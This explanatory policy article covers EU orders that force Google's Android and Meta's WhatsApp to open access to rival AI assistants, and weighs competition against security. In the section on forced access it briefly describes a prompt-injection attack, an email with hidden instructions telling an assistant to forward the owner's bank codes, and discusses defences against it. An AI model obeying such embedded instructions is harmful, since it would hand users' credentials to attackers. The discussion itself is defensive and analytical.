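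| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unasked, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Follow live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| **Actions** | | |
| Structured integration | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate another app in the background, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
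| **Resources** | | |
| Models already on the phone | Use Google's small Gemini Nano models | No |
| The assistant's own models | Run them on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the person uses another app | No |

Google must provide all of this free, on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own. It must not make access depend on whether an assistant is the default, or add unnecessary steps to the settings. When Gemini gains a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Most of the changes are due by August 1, 2027. Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

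On September 28 Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The case is pending.

### Admission compared with equal access

The Commission can easily check whether Meta is obeying the WhatsApp order, because it only has to see whether rival chatbots can send free replies. But rivals are still much less prominent in the app than Meta AI, which has its own button. Users have to find a rival chatbot and start a conversation with it. The order also restores the 2025 terms, so it gives rivals no right to match any new abilities Meta AI gains inside WhatsApp.

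The Android decision gives rivals much more, but compliance is harder to verify. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) compares it with the April draft, which often required Google to provide specific programming interfaces. Outside developers can test a documented interface themselves. For activation and actions inside apps, the final decision mostly prescribes results instead, so the Commission will have to establish whether rivals' assistants work as well as Gemini. The draft also required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Google must now do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, so rival developers have less evidence for complaints.

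Neither remedy makes a rival the default. Phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, set it as the default and charge for that position. If people treat assistants as they treat search engines, few will switch to a rival just because it has equal functions. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, far more Google users switched to Bing after trying it than after being made to choose a search engine. Separate wake words could therefore help more than a choice screen, because someone could try ChatGPT for one task without giving up Gemini.

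Google has to open several of its own apps to rival assistants, including Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Other companies can still limit what these assistants do in their apps, because structured integration lets an assistant perform only the tasks that an app's developer has chosen to offer. An assistant might be able to use screen automation to reach a shop that refuses to cooperate, although Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that the shop would fight this.

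The two orders also do little for the suppliers that an assistant chooses among, such as taxi companies, because neither sets rules for how the assistant should choose. More competition between assistants would at least give those suppliers other routes to customers.

### When forced access removes a useful check

Forced access makes people less safe if the platform had been screening out dangerous assistants and nothing else would stop them. Meta's ban excluded chatbots because of the business they were in, however safe they were, so it was not a safety screen. A chatbot on WhatsApp also mainly receives what people choose to send it. Meta could deal with heavy traffic by setting the same limits for every business.

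Google has a stronger case on Android, because an assistant that can read messages and operate apps can do serious damage if someone else takes control of it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to forward the owner's bank codes. Requiring the owner's permission would not prevent this, because the owner has already allowed the assistant to read email and send messages.

Apple (2026) made this argument in its response to the April draft. It objected that the draft relied almost entirely on user consent and seemed to give Google no way to exclude a developer known to be acting unlawfully. Google later published a post quoting several critics of the draft, including the security consultant David Rogers, who called it "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world". Apple's point about consent is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in the outcome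 because the Commission could try to impose similar rules on the iPhone.

The Commission added certification after that criticism. Google may now require assistants to meet privacy and security standards before they use the five most sensitive features, with a decision on each application due within four weeks. Google still objected in July that the ruling gave outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do (Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*). Certification could provide equivalent vetting for those five features. The objection is stronger for ambient data, which the Commission did not include among them. Android apps can already use the microphone and camera with permission, but an assistant that continuously monitors the microphone and screen could collect far more.

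Certification also gives Google back some control over its competitors. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves any outside certifying body, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Some criteria are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. In a 2025 decision on the iPhone, the Commission said a gatekeeper could not have discretion over which companies get this kind of access.

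A rival that loses its certificate would lose most of the functions that let it compete with Gemini. The check would be harder to misuse if an independent body made the decisions, tested Gemini against the same criteria and published its reasons for each suspension. That body would also have to keep testing assistants after approving them.

Permission works better when the phone asks for it just before a risky action. Requiring confirmation before each payment or before a message to a stranger would limit what a hijacked assistant could do. But frequent requests could lose their effect, like ClawHub's warnings.

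Apple suggested instead that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out the actions it classified as safe. This could protect users even if a certified assistant was later hijacked. But it would also put a second router, run by Apple or Google, between every rival and the user's apps, and that router could delay or refuse any request.

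Liability could give developers a reason to prevent harms that certification misses. Apple complained that companies gaining access would "bear little responsibility if things go wrong". The Commission points out that EU law on privacy and product security still applies. Lawmakers could also make an assistant's provider compensate users for actions the users did not authorise. Enforcing such a rule would require reliable logs to show whether the assistant, the app or the phone was at fault, and small providers might need insurance to pay large claims.

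### Competition authorities on assistants as gatekeepers

In its July documents, the Commission described AI assistants as "becoming a primary way for users to interact with their mobile devices" and said Gemini was uniquely placed to lead on phones. Ribera made a similar prediction in June when explaining why the Commission could not wait for the WhatsApp investigation to end. The Commission's July order on sharing Google's search data also covers chatbots with search functions, starting in January 2027.

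These decisions treat companies such as OpenAI as challengers that need protection from the owners of phones, messaging apps and search engines. They place no duties on an assistant that becomes a gatekeeper itself. The Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services that can make a company a gatekeeper, but Gemini was not among the Google services that the Commission designated in 2023.

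Britain's Competition and Markets Authority made a similar distinction when it brought Google's search business under special regulation in October 2025. It included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant, and said it would keep Gemini's exclusion under review. Its 2026 rule on fair ranking therefore covers a recommendation in an AI Overview but may not cover the same recommendation from Gemini.
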